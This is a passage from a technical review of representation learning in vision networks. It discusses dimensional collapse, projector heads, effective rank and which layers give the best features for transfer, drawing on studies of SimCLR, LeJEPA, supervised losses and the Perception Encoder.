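If the classifier knows the centres exactly, the chance that it mistakes an image of class $i$ for class $j$ is at most $4\tilde V_{ij}/(1+4\tilde V_{ij})$. This is the lowest bound possible from $\tilde V_{ij}$ alone. When the standard deviation along the line joining the centres is a quarter of the distance between them, $\tilde V_{ij}$ is 1/16 and the bound is 20%. If the variation is normally distributed, the actual chance is about 2%. Variation in other directions has no effect, however large it is.

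Luthra and colleagues trained networks with SimCLR and three other self-supervised methods for 1,000 epochs on a small subset of ImageNet. The directional quantity fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125, while the corresponding measure for total variance fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. The networks became good at separating classes but kept a lot of variation that the classification did not use.

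That unused variation can reduce accuracy when labels are few, because the classifier has to estimate each class's centre from them. If the total variance within a class is ten times the squared distance between two centres, an average over five examples misses the true centre by more than that distance. The errors lie mostly in irrelevant directions, but a new image also varies in those directions, so it can end up nearer to the wrong estimated centre by chance. An average over 1,000 examples misses the true centre by only about a tenth of the distance between the centres, so the extra dimensions are harmless.

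The same framework also gives a better argument for high rank than Cover's theorem does, because it concerns the number of different tasks. Take two independent, balanced yes-or-no labellings of the same images, such as whether an object is red and whether it is large. Luthra and colleagues prove that if $\tilde V$ is small for both, the two class-separating directions must be nearly perpendicular. With equal distances between the centres and $\tilde V = 0.01$, the cosine of the angle between them is at most 0.2. The small overlaps also add up, since every other labelling contributes some variance along a given direction, so at this value of $\tilde V$ a hundred independent labellings need at least 97 dimensions.

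Luthra and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size. The directions for the different properties became nearly perpendicular as a ResNet-18 trained without labels. A network for many unrelated tasks therefore needs many dimensions, each carrying a different useful property. Spreading noise over the empty directions would raise the effective rank without helping with any task.

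### Features grouped by the source classes

Networks trained with labels provide an older example of features that look good on the source task and transfer badly. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses and then trained linear probes on eight other datasets. To measure how tightly the features were grouped by class, they used

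$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. A value of 1 means that all the images in a class point in the same direction. Four of the nine losses, with probe accuracy on three of the datasets, show the pattern.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation $R^2$ | Food | Cars | Pets |
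|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the usual loss) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Every alternative loss beat the usual one on ImageNet, though squared error's gain was not statistically significant. Across the losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and class separation from 0.236 to 0.770, while accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between losses because only one setting changed.

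Keeping differences between images of the same class doesn't help a network recognise ImageNet's classes, but a later task may depend on those differences, for example if it divides one ImageNet class into several car models. Kornblith and colleagues describe the features as overfitted to the ImageNet classes, not to the training images. When they trained a new classifier for those classes on a small set of images, tightly grouped features did better than loosely grouped ones. Slightly tighter grouping helped on only one of the eight datasets, the pet dataset, which fits this explanation because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

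Effective rank can be high even when the features have lost all variation within classes. If every ImageNet image collapsed onto its class centre and the 1,000 centres were equally far apart, the features would spread evenly over 999 directions and RankMe, which estimates effective rank, would be 999. The features would still contain nothing about an image except its class. A network with a lower RankMe that kept some variation within classes could transfer much better.

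The effect almost disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses, and the best loss beat the usual one by only 0.2 points. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which fine-tuning changes a lot anyway. The study covered only supervised networks of moderate size, and Kornblith and colleagues suggested that larger datasets with more classes might weaken the conflict between source accuracy and transfer.

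*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that limiting within-class collapse during pre-training improves transfer, but only up to a point. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of which new classes transfer poorly. It analyses a two-layer network after a single gradient step, in the limit where the network's width, the input dimension and the number of examples all grow together. In the two-class case, training adds a component that depends on $\beta^\top x$, where $\beta$ is the direction that separates the source classes and $x$ is the input.

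Two new classes become easier to separate if their averages have large products with $\beta$ of opposite sign, and harder if the signs are the same. For a network trained to tell dogs from cars, wolves and lorries would probably fall on opposite sides, while lorries and vans would both fall on the car side and end up close together. Inputs perpendicular to $\beta$ keep almost the same features they had in the random starting network. As expected, Yoo and colleagues found in larger networks, using product, car and bird photographs, that adding source classes related to the new ones improved the grouping of the new classes, while adding unrelated ones did not.

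Contrastive training has no source classes, but it treats each image as its own class, with the augmented views as members. If the result of Yoo and colleagues carries over to this setting, two classes in a later task will be hard to separate when augmentation regularly makes one look like the other, as colour distortion does with ripe and unripe tomatoes. Kornblith and colleagues also note a parallel in the original SimCLR experiments, where the loss settings that gave the best accuracy at matching views did not give the best features for a linear probe.

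## Where in the network the dimensions are lost

If only the projector output collapses, later tasks are not directly affected, because engineers discard the projector after training. If the backbone features collapse, they may lack directions that a later task needs. In most early work, researchers held that the projector keeps collapse out of the backbone. However, some networks from 2026 have few effective directions in their backbone features and many in their projector output.

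### Training with and without a projector

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with each of two projectors and with none, then ran a linear probe on the 2,048 backbone features.

| Projector during training | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two layers, nonlinear | 66.5% |
| One linear layer | 61.1% |
| None | 51.5% |

They also compared the covariance spectra of the backbone features. The spectrum collapsed without a projector, when the loss acts directly on those features, but not with either projector. Manna and colleagues found the same in a ResNet-50 trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the singular values dropped sharply only without a projector.

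Rank and accuracy fall together in these experiments, but removing the projector both lowers the rank and applies the pressure for invariance directly to the backbone features. That pressure can erase information about colour or orientation even if many directions survive, so the 15-point gap combines both effects. The gap is much smaller on small images. Manna and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and scored it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images. Accuracy was 86.1% with a projector and 84.5% without on CIFAR-10, and 56.3% and 52.8% on CIFAR-100.

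### Applying the loss to a slice of the features

The theory of aligned layers from Jing and colleagues implies that a linear projector needs neither full rank nor a rotation, since the backbone can learn the rotation. They tested this with DirectCLR, which has no trainable projector. It takes the first $d_0$ of the 2,048 backbone features, rescales them to unit length and computes InfoNCE on them. This is the same as using a fixed projector matrix with $d_0$ ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. After training, the probe uses all 2,048 features.

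DirectCLR reached 62.7% accuracy, slightly above a trainable linear projector and well below a nonlinear one. Accuracy fell when $d_0$ was very small, because the loss then gave the network too little to learn from. It also fell as $d_0$ approached 2,048, where the method becomes SimCLR without a projector.

| Variant | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| No projector | 51.5% |
| Trainable orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
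| Trainable matrix | 61.1% |
| Trainable diagonal matrix | 60.2% |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3% |
| DirectCLR (fixed, diagonal and low-rank) | 62.7% |
| New random slice at every step | 43.0% |
| DirectCLR, with the probe on the trained slice only | 47.9% |

A square orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot change any cosine similarity or the loss. The 0.7-point difference between the first two rows is therefore probably noise between runs. Relative to that noise, the trainable diagonal matrix performs about as well as the unrestricted one, and DirectCLR's 1.6-point advantage over the unrestricted matrix is small. All three gain about ten points over no projector, which is far more than the noise, because they treat some directions differently from others.

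The slice also has to stay the same throughout training. A variant that changed it at random, so that the loss eventually acted on every feature, did worse than SimCLR without a projector.

The last row is the most surprising. The trained slice alone gives 47.9%, so the features outside it add almost 15 points, although the loss never acts on them directly. They hold useful information because of the way a ResNet is built. Its last block takes a vector $h$ and computes

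$$r = h + F(h)$$

before a final ReLU, where $F$ is a short stack of convolutions and $r$ becomes the backbone features. The gradient of the loss with respect to $r$ is zero outside the slice. But the part of $F(h)$ inside the slice depends on all the channels of $h$, so the gradient that flows back through $F$ reaches all of them. The earlier layers learn to improve the whole of $h$, and the addition then copies $h$ into $r$, including the channels outside the slice.

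Inside the slice, $F$ therefore works as a nonlinear projector that reshapes features to suit the loss, while outside the slice the last block mostly passes on its input features. This is why DirectCLR can prevent collapse without a separate projector, but it also makes the method depend on the skip connection, which adds $h$.

In a standard ResNet-50, the gradient that reaches $h$ is not full rank, although Jing and colleagues describe it that way. $F$ begins by compressing the 2,048 channels to 512, so at any one step the gradients can span at most 512 directions through $F$ and $d_0$ more through the skip connection. Every channel receives a gradient, but the gradients of different channels are not independent.

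### The layer next to the loss

If the last block of a ResNet can act as a projector, collapse should appear in the layer where the loss is applied and fade in the layers before it. Manna and colleagues tested this by comparing the spectra of the backbone's last two layers, with and without a projector, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. Without a projector, the last layer clearly collapsed on all three, while the spectrum of the layer before it hardly changed. With a projector, the low singular values appeared in the projector's last layer. They conclude that a backbone trained without a projector uses its last layer as a makeshift one. Later tasks then use the output of this makeshift projector instead of its input.

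The same study compared the covariance matrices of SimCLR's projector output and backbone features. In the projector output, the off-diagonal entries were small compared with the diagonal ones, so InfoNCE had largely removed the correlations between coordinates. The backbone features lacked this pattern, so the loss only partly affects the layers before the one it acts on. When both methods were trained without a projector, Barlow Twins collapsed even more than SimCLR, although its loss explicitly penalizes correlated coordinates.

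To explain why the last layer loses directions, Manna and colleagues treat it as a linear map $h = Wx$, where $x$ is the output of the layer before. The covariance of $h$ is $W\Sigma_x W^\top$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of $x$. If $p$ is a unit eigenvector of that covariance with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$\lambda = q^\top \Sigma_x\, q, \qquad q = W^\top p$$

The vector $q$ gives the weights with which the last layer feeds direction $p$. If $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\Sigma_x$, it follows that

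$$\lambda_{\min}\,\|q\|^2 \;\leq\; \lambda \;\leq\; \lambda_{\max}\,\|q\|^2$$

When the last layer's inputs vary along every direction, $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, so $\lambda$ can be zero only if $q$ is zero. An output direction then collapses exactly when the weights that feed it are all zero, so the collapse comes from the last layer rather than its input.

Real collapse is only approximate, so the conclusion depends on how evenly the inputs vary. Suppose the output variance along $p$ is $10^{-6}$. If the smallest input variance is 1, the inequality limits the length of $q$ to 0.001, so the weights must be tiny. If the smallest input variance is also $10^{-6}$, the length of $q$ can be as large as 1, and a last layer with ordinary weights would be passing on low variance already present in its input. Manna and colleagues assume well-conditioned input, meaning that the largest and smallest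 input variances are similar, but they also report that the input to the last layer is badly conditioned in trained contrastive networks.

Their second proposition drops the assumption and allows three causes of a collapsed output direction. The last layer's weights along it may be small, the last layer may respond only to directions that the previous layer suppresses, or the two layers together may respond only to directions in which their input barely varies. A collapsed output therefore does not prove that the earlier weight matrices have low rank. This contradicts the reasoning behind WeRank, a 2024 method that regularizes the weights of every layer on the theory that collapse begins in the early ones.

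The direct evidence for vanishing weights is weaker than the evidence from the spectra. Manna and colleagues measured the norm of each channel's weights in a SimCLR backbone trained without a projector, and found that several channels in the last convolution had norms close to zero. But a direction can collapse even if no channel has small weights. If two output channels copy the same input, their difference is always zero, although each has a weight of 1. The batch-normalised network of Hua and colleagues was close to this case, with full variance in every coordinate and correlations of 0.99.

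Small weights do not necessarily cause collapse in a standard ResNet. Batch normalisation, which the theory omits, rescales each channel directly after the convolution, so the size of the weights has little effect on the variance of the output. If the weights of the residual branch $F$ were zero, the block would pass on its input with its rank unchanged. The spectra are good evidence that the contrastive loss affects the layer it acts on most, but the cause of the collapse in that layer is still unclear.

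### Holding some outputs constant

Ouyang and colleagues argued that a projector helps by acting as an information bottleneck. Manna and colleagues reasoned that, if so, a network without a projector should also improve when forced to use fewer output dimensions. They trained a ResNet-18 with 512 outputs, letting some vary and fixing the rest at a constant. The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100.

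| Value of the fixed outputs | 200 outputs vary | 400 vary | 480 vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2%, 49.4% | 84.2%, 52.2% | 84.7%, 52.5% |
| $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$ | 82.5%, 48.6% | 84.0%, 50.9% | 84.4%, 51.8% |
| 1 | 78.9%, 41.1% | 79.8%, 44.3% | 80.9%, 45.9% |

No setting came close to the 86.1% and 56.3% of SimCLR with a projector. The best one, with 32 outputs fixed at zero, only matched the 84.5% and 52.8% of the unrestricted network without a projector. Fixing more outputs gave worse results. The spectra of these networks also differed from those of networks that had collapsed on their own.

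The damage from a constant of 1 probably has little to do with rank, since fixing the same outputs at zero lowers the rank just as much. SimCLR compares images by the cosine similarity of their output vectors, and a shared constant makes all the vectors similar. If 312 outputs are fixed at 1, they add 312 to every squared length. If the other 200 add 100, the similarity between two images cannot fall below $(312-100)/412 \approx 0.51$. The network would have to make the varying outputs very large to push images apart.

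Manna and colleagues conclude that the projector is more than an information bottleneck, but their forced-collapse experiment is only a weak test of the bottleneck account because it puts the restriction in the wrong place. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the filter sits between the backbone features and the loss, so the features can keep what the filter removes. In the experiment, the restricted outputs are themselves the features, so the later task cannot use anything they lose. The experiment does rule out the possibility that a low-rank output is useful in itself.

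DirectCLR is closer to the arrangement Ouyang and colleagues describe, because the loss uses only part of the representation while the classifier uses all of it. In the same CIFAR experiments it reached 85.2% and 53.2%, only slightly better than the baseline without a projector. On ImageNet it was 11 points better, so CIFAR's small images may make it hard to distinguish these accounts.

The two groups also explain DirectCLR differently. Manna and colleagues attribute the higher rank of its features to the untrained outputs, whose weights keep their random initial values and so still produce some variance. This may explain part of the rank, but random variation unrelated to the image could not add 15 points of accuracy. The untrained weights act on trained inputs, which the skip connection supplies directly.

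### High rank in the projector output, low rank in the backbone

The 2023 *Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* generalised the early findings. It reports that representations collapse to different degrees after the projector, depending on the method, but do not collapse before it. This is consistent with the results of Jing and colleagues, who found about 30 empty directions among the 128 in the projector output and no collapse in the backbone.

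*λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for VICReg, LeJEPA and VISReg, whose losses explicitly penalize collapse in the projector output. VISReg is a newer method that controls both the variance of the outputs and the shape of their distribution. As a fraction of the layer's width, RankMe was typically higher in the projector output than in the backbone features, which stayed low in rank, especially with LeJEPA and VISReg. For a small vision transformer trained with LeJEPA on the 100-class ImageNet subset, RankMe at the backbone was 0.07 of the width, or about 36 out of 512.

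A two-dimensional example from Demirel and colleagues shows how this is possible. Let $X$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the backbone features be $h = (X, 0)$. The second feature is always 0, so the covariance matrix of $h$ has rank one. Now let the projector output be $(X, |X|)$.

| $X$ | Backbone features | Projector output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
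| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The variance of $X$ is $2/3$, and the variance of $|X|$ is $2/3 - (2/3)^2 = 2/9$. The covariance of $X$ and $|X|$ is the average of $X|X|$, which is zero because the values for −1 and 1 cancel. The covariance matrix of the output is therefore diagonal, with entries $2/3$ and $2/9$, and has rank two. The projector moves three points on a line to the corners of a triangle. Two ReLU units are enough to compute this map, since $|X| = \mathrm{ReLU}(X) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-X)$ and $X = \mathrm{ReLU}(X) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-X)$.

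If the projector also multiplied the second output by $\sqrt{3}$, both variances would be $2/3$ and the output would be isotropic. A loss that depended only on the covariance of the output would then produce no gradient pushing the backbone towards a second dimension. The example proves that a high-rank projector output does not guarantee a high-rank backbone, but it does not show how often this happens in trained networks.

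A linear projector could not do this, because multiplying by a matrix never raises strict rank, but it can raise RankMe by amplifying weak directions. For example, backbone features with singular values 10, 10, 1 and 1 have a RankMe of 2.71, and a linear projector that multiplies the two weak directions by ten raises this to 4. Chaudhry considers how a low-rank output affects the backbone. If the optimiser shrinks every backbone direction that does not help the loss, after enough training a linear projector with $k$ outputs limits the backbone to at most $k$ dimensions. A nonlinear projector does not impose this limit.

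Chaudhry's theorem describes the limit of long training, and the ImageNet runs by Jing and colleagues were evidently far from that limit. Their backbones kept a broad spectrum after 100 epochs with a linear projector, and also with DirectCLR, whose fixed projector has rank only $d_0$. The skip connection may also help keep the spectrum broad, since the theorem assumes that the optimiser can shrink unused directions independently of the others.

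### How far the two findings conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different methods. Chaudhry compared the backbones and projectors of publicly released networks and found that the projector of DINO, which learns by matching a slowly changing copy of itself, reduces the number of dimensions the features occupy, while the projector of VICReg, whose loss requires a full-rank output, increases it. The findings of Demirel and colleagues come mainly from methods that, like VICReg, explicitly constrain the output. Such a loss can cause the projector to create directions that the backbone lacks. InfoNCE has no such explicit constraint, and Jing and colleagues first found empty directions in the projector output of SimCLR, which is trained with InfoNCE.

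A projector can also lose directions and create them at the same time. Chaudhry rotated CIFAR-10 images gradually and measured how far the outputs moved. The average squared spread was 0.0225 in the 512 backbone features and 0.0010 in the 2,048 projector outputs, about 22 times smaller, while the distance between classes shrank only about fourfold from backbone to projector. The projector nearly erased the small movements that rotation causes, although it was four times as wide as the backbone. Strict or effective rank, computed over a whole dataset, would not reveal this kind of loss.

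The papers also measure collapse differently. Early papers looked for a cliff in a plotted spectrum, where some values suddenly fall to nearly zero, while Demirel and colleagues report RankMe. The two methods could lead to opposite conclusions about a backbone whose spectrum is smooth but steep. If the $i$-th of 512 eigenvalues is proportional to $i^{-2.5}$, the logarithmic plot has no cliff, but RankMe is only about 43, or 8% of the width.

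The LeJEPA backbone's low RankMe comes from how images differ from one another, not from a large offset common to all of them. The offset was large, since two different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.58. But if one direction held 58% of the squared length and the other 511 shared the rest equally, RankMe would still be about 457, or 0.89 of the width, far above the measured 0.07. Demirel and colleagues confirmed this by applying LeJEPA's regulariser to the backbone as well, which cut the average similarity from 0.58 to 0.01 but raised RankMe only from 0.07 to 0.09 of the width.

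Comparing the ranks of the two layers as fractions of their widths can also mislead. *PEIRA* (2026) reports the RankMe of both layers in a ResNet-50 trained with its own method on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The projector output scored about 248 out of 256, or 97%, and the backbone about 1,314 out of 2,048, or 64%. The backbone has the lower rank as a fraction of its width, but more than five times as many effective directions as the projector output. Its score changed by only about 2% when the method's main setting varied twentyfold. Both layers can therefore have high rank, and regularising the output does not necessarily lead to the low backbone rank seen in LeJEPA.

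The networks also differ. Jing and colleagues and *PEIRA* used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, while Demirel and colleagues used a small vision transformer 384 units wide. For LeJEPA and VISReg, Demirel and colleagues measured a 512-dimensional vector just before the projector, so an extra layer must have widened the transformer's output. If that layer is linear, at most 384 of the 512 dimensions can carry variance, which caps the score at 0.75 of the width. This cap explains little of a score of 0.07, but the extra layer shows that papers place the boundary between backbone and projector differently.

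The rank of LeJEPA's projector output depends on its width. *UR-JEPA* (2026) measured about 5,000 outputs of a LeJEPA network with a 32-dimensional projector on each of three image datasets. The outputs were close to isotropic, with the largest covariance eigenvalue at most 3.6 times the smallest. Das and Chaudhari, by contrast, found that a vision transformer's outputs were far from isotropic.

Das and Chaudhari offer a calculation that can explain the difference. If the outputs spread evenly over $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the variance along the random lines that LeJEPA's regulariser checks differs from one line to the next, and the size of those differences, as a variance, is

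$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

LeJEPA's regulariser checks the projector's output along random directions, so it can detect collapse only when the output's variance differs between directions by clearly more than the sampling noise. If the average variance is 1, estimating it from a batch of $B$ images adds noise with a variance of about $2/B$, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256. When half of the dimensions are empty, the differences between directions have a variance of 0.059 at a width of 32 and 0.008 at a width of 256. The regulariser would easily detect the collapse in the narrow output, but in the wide output the signal is no larger than the noise. A wide LeJEPA projector can therefore also be partly collapsed, and its high rank compared with the backbone does not mean that it is isotropic.

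The *Cookbook*'s statement is accurate for ResNets trained with a projector and inspected for a sharp drop in the spectrum, but it is not a general rule, and it may also fail for contrastive training. Demirel and colleagues also trained the small vision transformer with SimCLR, and its backbone RankMe rose substantially when they added a term that penalizes low variance in the backbone, as it did with the other five methods they tried. SimCLR's own loss and projector had therefore left the backbone well below the rank it could reach.

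## Which layer gives the best features for transfer

Engineers discard the projector after training because the backbone features usually work better. For some later tasks, though, the best features are inside the projector, and for others they are many layers before the end of the backbone. Researchers find the best layer by training a separate probe on each layer's output.

### Probing one layer at a time

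In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) treat removing top layers as a general method, separate from the decision to add a projector. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, both with labels and with self-supervised losses including SimCLR, Barlow Twins and BYOL. Each network had a three-layer projector, and every layer had 2,048 outputs like the backbone, so width could not affect the comparison. In the self-supervised networks, a linear probe on the backbone features was up to 30 points more accurate on ImageNet than one on the last projector layer. In the supervised network, the last projector layer gave the best accuracy, and the backbone was clearly worse.

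The best layer also changed with the later task.

| Training on ImageNet | Later task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | ImageNet classes | Last projector layer |
| With labels | Places205 (scenes), CLEVR (computer-generated shapes) | Second projector layer |
| SimCLR | ImageNet classes | Backbone |
| SimCLR | EuroSAT (satellite images), CLEVR, ImageNet with 1% of the labels | First projector layer |

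In the supervised network, the best layer was further from the output when the task differed from the training task. With SimCLR, the best layer for satellite images was nearer the output than the best layer for ImageNet. SimCLR is trained to match views, not to recognise ImageNet classes, so a task's distance from ImageNet is the wrong measure of how far it is from SimCLR's training task. Bordes and colleagues do not propose another measure, so their results show that the best layer depends on the task but not how to predict it. The best layer also depends on the architecture. When they replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer, the best SimCLR layer for ImageNet moved from the backbone to the first projector layer.

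The best layer can depend on what is being predicted, even on the same images. Bordes and colleagues rendered 3D objects, controlling each object's rotation, the colour of the floor and the lighting. A network trained to predict rotation gave the best rotation estimates at its last layer, but the best estimates of the spotlight's position came three to five layers earlier. In a SimCLR network, the last block of the backbone gave the best estimates of rotation, and the block before it gave the best estimates of the spotlight's colour.

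Removing too many layers can also hurt. On ImageNet photographs with added corruptions such as noise, removing the last two projector layers lowered the supervised network's average error from 59.0% to 58.0%, but removing the remaining projector layer as well raised it to 63.3%.

Bordes and colleagues trained SimCLR with three kinds of positive pair, keeping the loss and architecture fixed. With the usual pairs, the backbone performed much better than the projector output on ImageNet. When they paired each image with its nearest neighbour, found using an earlier self-supervised network, the backbone's advantage shrank on several downstream tasks. When they paired any two images of the same class, the projector output performed much better than the backbone on ImageNet, even with a probe trained on only 1% of the labels. Late layers keep the information that the two images in a pair share,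 so they work best for tasks that depend on exactly that information.

When Bordes and colleagues varied settings such as SimCLR's temperature, backbone accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed while projector accuracy changed a lot, and the two did not always rise and fall together. This is a reason for caution when judging the backbone by the projector output, as Garrido and colleagues do with RankMe.

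### Widening the backbone output

Besides cutting layers, widening the backbone's output is another way to recover information that the loss would discard. Bordes, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *A surprisingly simple technique to control the pretraining bias for better transfer*, kept the projector fixed and varied only the number of outputs of the last ResNet-50 block, from the usual 2,048 down to 512 and up to 32,768. They trained each network on ImageNet for 100 epochs and ran linear probes on the backbone features.

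| Later task | SimCLR, 512 outputs | SimCLR, 2,048 | SimCLR, 32,768 | Supervised, 512 outputs | Supervised, 2,048 | Supervised, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 66.3% | 71.1% | 76.2% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | 28.9% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 56.4% | 54.1% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.9% | 57.1% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 62.0% | 72.6% |
| Places205 | 46.6% | 50.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 55.7% |
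| EuroSAT | 87.3% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 84.5% | 88.8% | 95.9% |

Widening the output helped SimCLR on every task, and VICReg and BYOL behaved similarly. Widening also helped the supervised network on every dataset except ImageNet, where the narrowest output was best. Kornblith and colleagues found the same trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and transfer when they compared losses, but here the loss was fixed.

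Narrowing also helped supervised networks that Bordes and colleagues both trained and tested on iNaturalist. Their accuracy was 55.3% with 512 outputs and 47.6% with 32,768, while SimCLR's rose from 21.2% to 35.0% with the wider output. The supervised result shows that the rank limit on linear probes need not matter much in practice, because a probe on 512 features sorted new images into 8,142 classes more accurately than a probe on 32,768.

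Bordes and colleagues explain the benefit of width with a linear projector. If the backbone has $D$ outputs $h$ and the projector computes $K$ outputs $z = Wh$, the gradient that reaches the backbone is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = W^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image's features lies in a subspace of at most $\min(D, K)$ dimensions. With $D = 32{,}768$ and $K = 32$, the loss pushes these features along at most 32 directions at any step. Along the other directions, the features stay closer to random mixtures of what the earlier layers compute. DirectCLR relies on the same effect, but applies the loss directly to a fixed slice of the features.

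The experiment supports the argument. For a SimCLR backbone with 32,768 outputs, ImageNet accuracy was 46.7% without a projector, 65.5% with a linear projector of 8,192 outputs and 67.4% with a linear projector of 32 outputs. The backbone therefore had better features when trained with a projector whose output rank could not exceed 32 than with a much wider one. A three-layer nonlinear projector with 8,192 outputs per layer gave the highest accuracy, 71.1%.

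Some of the gain from width may come from the larger probe, since a linear classifier on 32,768 features has 16 times as many weights as one on 2,048. A three-layer nonlinear probe raised accuracy a lot for narrow SimCLR features and much less for wide ones, so the narrow features held some information that a linear probe could not use. The wide features were also sparse. In a VICReg network with 32,768 outputs, half of the values were exactly zero for 80% of the images. Bordes and colleagues did not measure effective rank, so it is unclear whether wide backbones use more directions or spread the same information over more coordinates. They also tested only ResNets.

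### A large image-text model

All of these networks learned from at most about a million images. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in a contrastive network trained on billions of captioned images and then on 22 million captioned videos. They froze its image backbone, a vision transformer with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters, and tested the layers on tasks that depend on where things are in an image.

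| Task | Best layer | Score at the best layer | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects through a video (higher is better) | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Labelling every pixel with a class (higher is better) | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 |
| Estimating depth, average error (lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 |

Bolya and colleagues describe the intermediate features as a rival to those of DINOv2, whose self-supervised training suits spatial tasks. This is true for tracking and depth, where the largest DINOv2 network scored 58.5 and 0.279, but its 48.7 on pixel labelling is far above the intermediate features' 41.5.

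Other networks also lost accuracy towards the output. On tracking, AIMv2, which learns by predicting image patches and captions, fell from 54.7 at its best layer to 29.3 at its last. OpenAI's CLIP, a contrastive model, fell only from 39.4 to 37.1. The loss therefore also occurs without contrastive training, and its size varies a lot between contrastive models.

Bolya and colleagues also connected three layers to a language model with 3 billion parameters. For each layer, they removed the layers above it and trained the rest of the backbone further, keeping the language model frozen.

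| Task with the language model | Layer 41 | Layer 47 | Layer 50 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents and charts | 65.5 | 65.9 | 56.6 |
| Questions about photographs | 75.4 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Questions about videos | 53.9 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Writing captions | 112.8 | 115.7 | 116.7 |

The last layer was best only for captioning, the task closest to matching images with captions. Using it hurt performance most on document reading, which needs fine detail. Further training did not remove the difference between layers, whereas in the supervised networks of Kornblith and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly removed the differences between loss functions.

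Bolya and colleagues traced the drop in tracking accuracy to a change inside the network. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, and each patch gathers information from others through attention. Up to layer 32, patches attend mostly to their neighbours. From layer 33, a few background patches become "global tokens" that every other patch attends to, so the last 18 layers work as a decoder that builds a summary of the whole image. The tracking test matches patches directly and cannot use that summary, so its accuracy peaks just before the change. Pixel labelling and depth estimation peak later because they also require information about what the objects are.

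The training recipe affected the intermediate layers much more than the last one. Bolya and colleagues added their changes to the standard CLIP recipe one at a time in a smaller version of the network and measured object detection. The best layer's score rose by almost 10 points, but the last layer stopped improving after the first change, a gradual increase in image resolution. Doubling the batch size and using a new optimiser both help the network fit the contrastive loss, but neither improved detection.

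### Moving the features to the output

Bolya and colleagues trained the network further so that its good features would appear at the output and engineers wouldn't have to search for the best layer for each task. For use with language models, they dropped the last three layers, connected layer 47 to a small Llama model and trained both on 70 million examples to predict the next word of captions and answers. Afterwards, the new last layer was the best one in every category of task, including finding the object that a phrase describes, although the added training contained no examples of that task. With another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the new network's average score on documents and charts was 72.4, compared with 60.8 for the best layer of the original network.

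Spatial tasks needed a different method because they do not share a decoder. Bolya and colleagues trained the last layer to reproduce the original network's layer 41 and to match the similarities between patches computed from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. The new last layer scored 61.5 on tracking, 48.9 on pixel labelling and 0.275 on depth. The first two results beat every layer of the original network, so the procedure added information, some of it probably from SAM 2.1. Depth estimates were better than those from the original last layer but worse than those from the original layer 39. Training only to reproduce layer 41 worked well for depth and pixel labelling but not for tracking, since that layer already has global tokens.

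### How the best layer varies with the task

If late layers specialise to the loss, they should be best for tasks that resemble it. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) supports this for CLIP, reporting that in a network of about a billion parameters, probes for meaning and the match between images and text became strong only about nine tenths of the way to the output. Captions do little to prepare a network for detecting AI-generated images, and *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that classifiers for this task did best on CLIP layers before the last.

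*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) tested three language models on tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. One of the models had been trained contrastively to produce text embeddings, which are meant for tasks like these. Even in that model, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by at least 2% in average accuracy.

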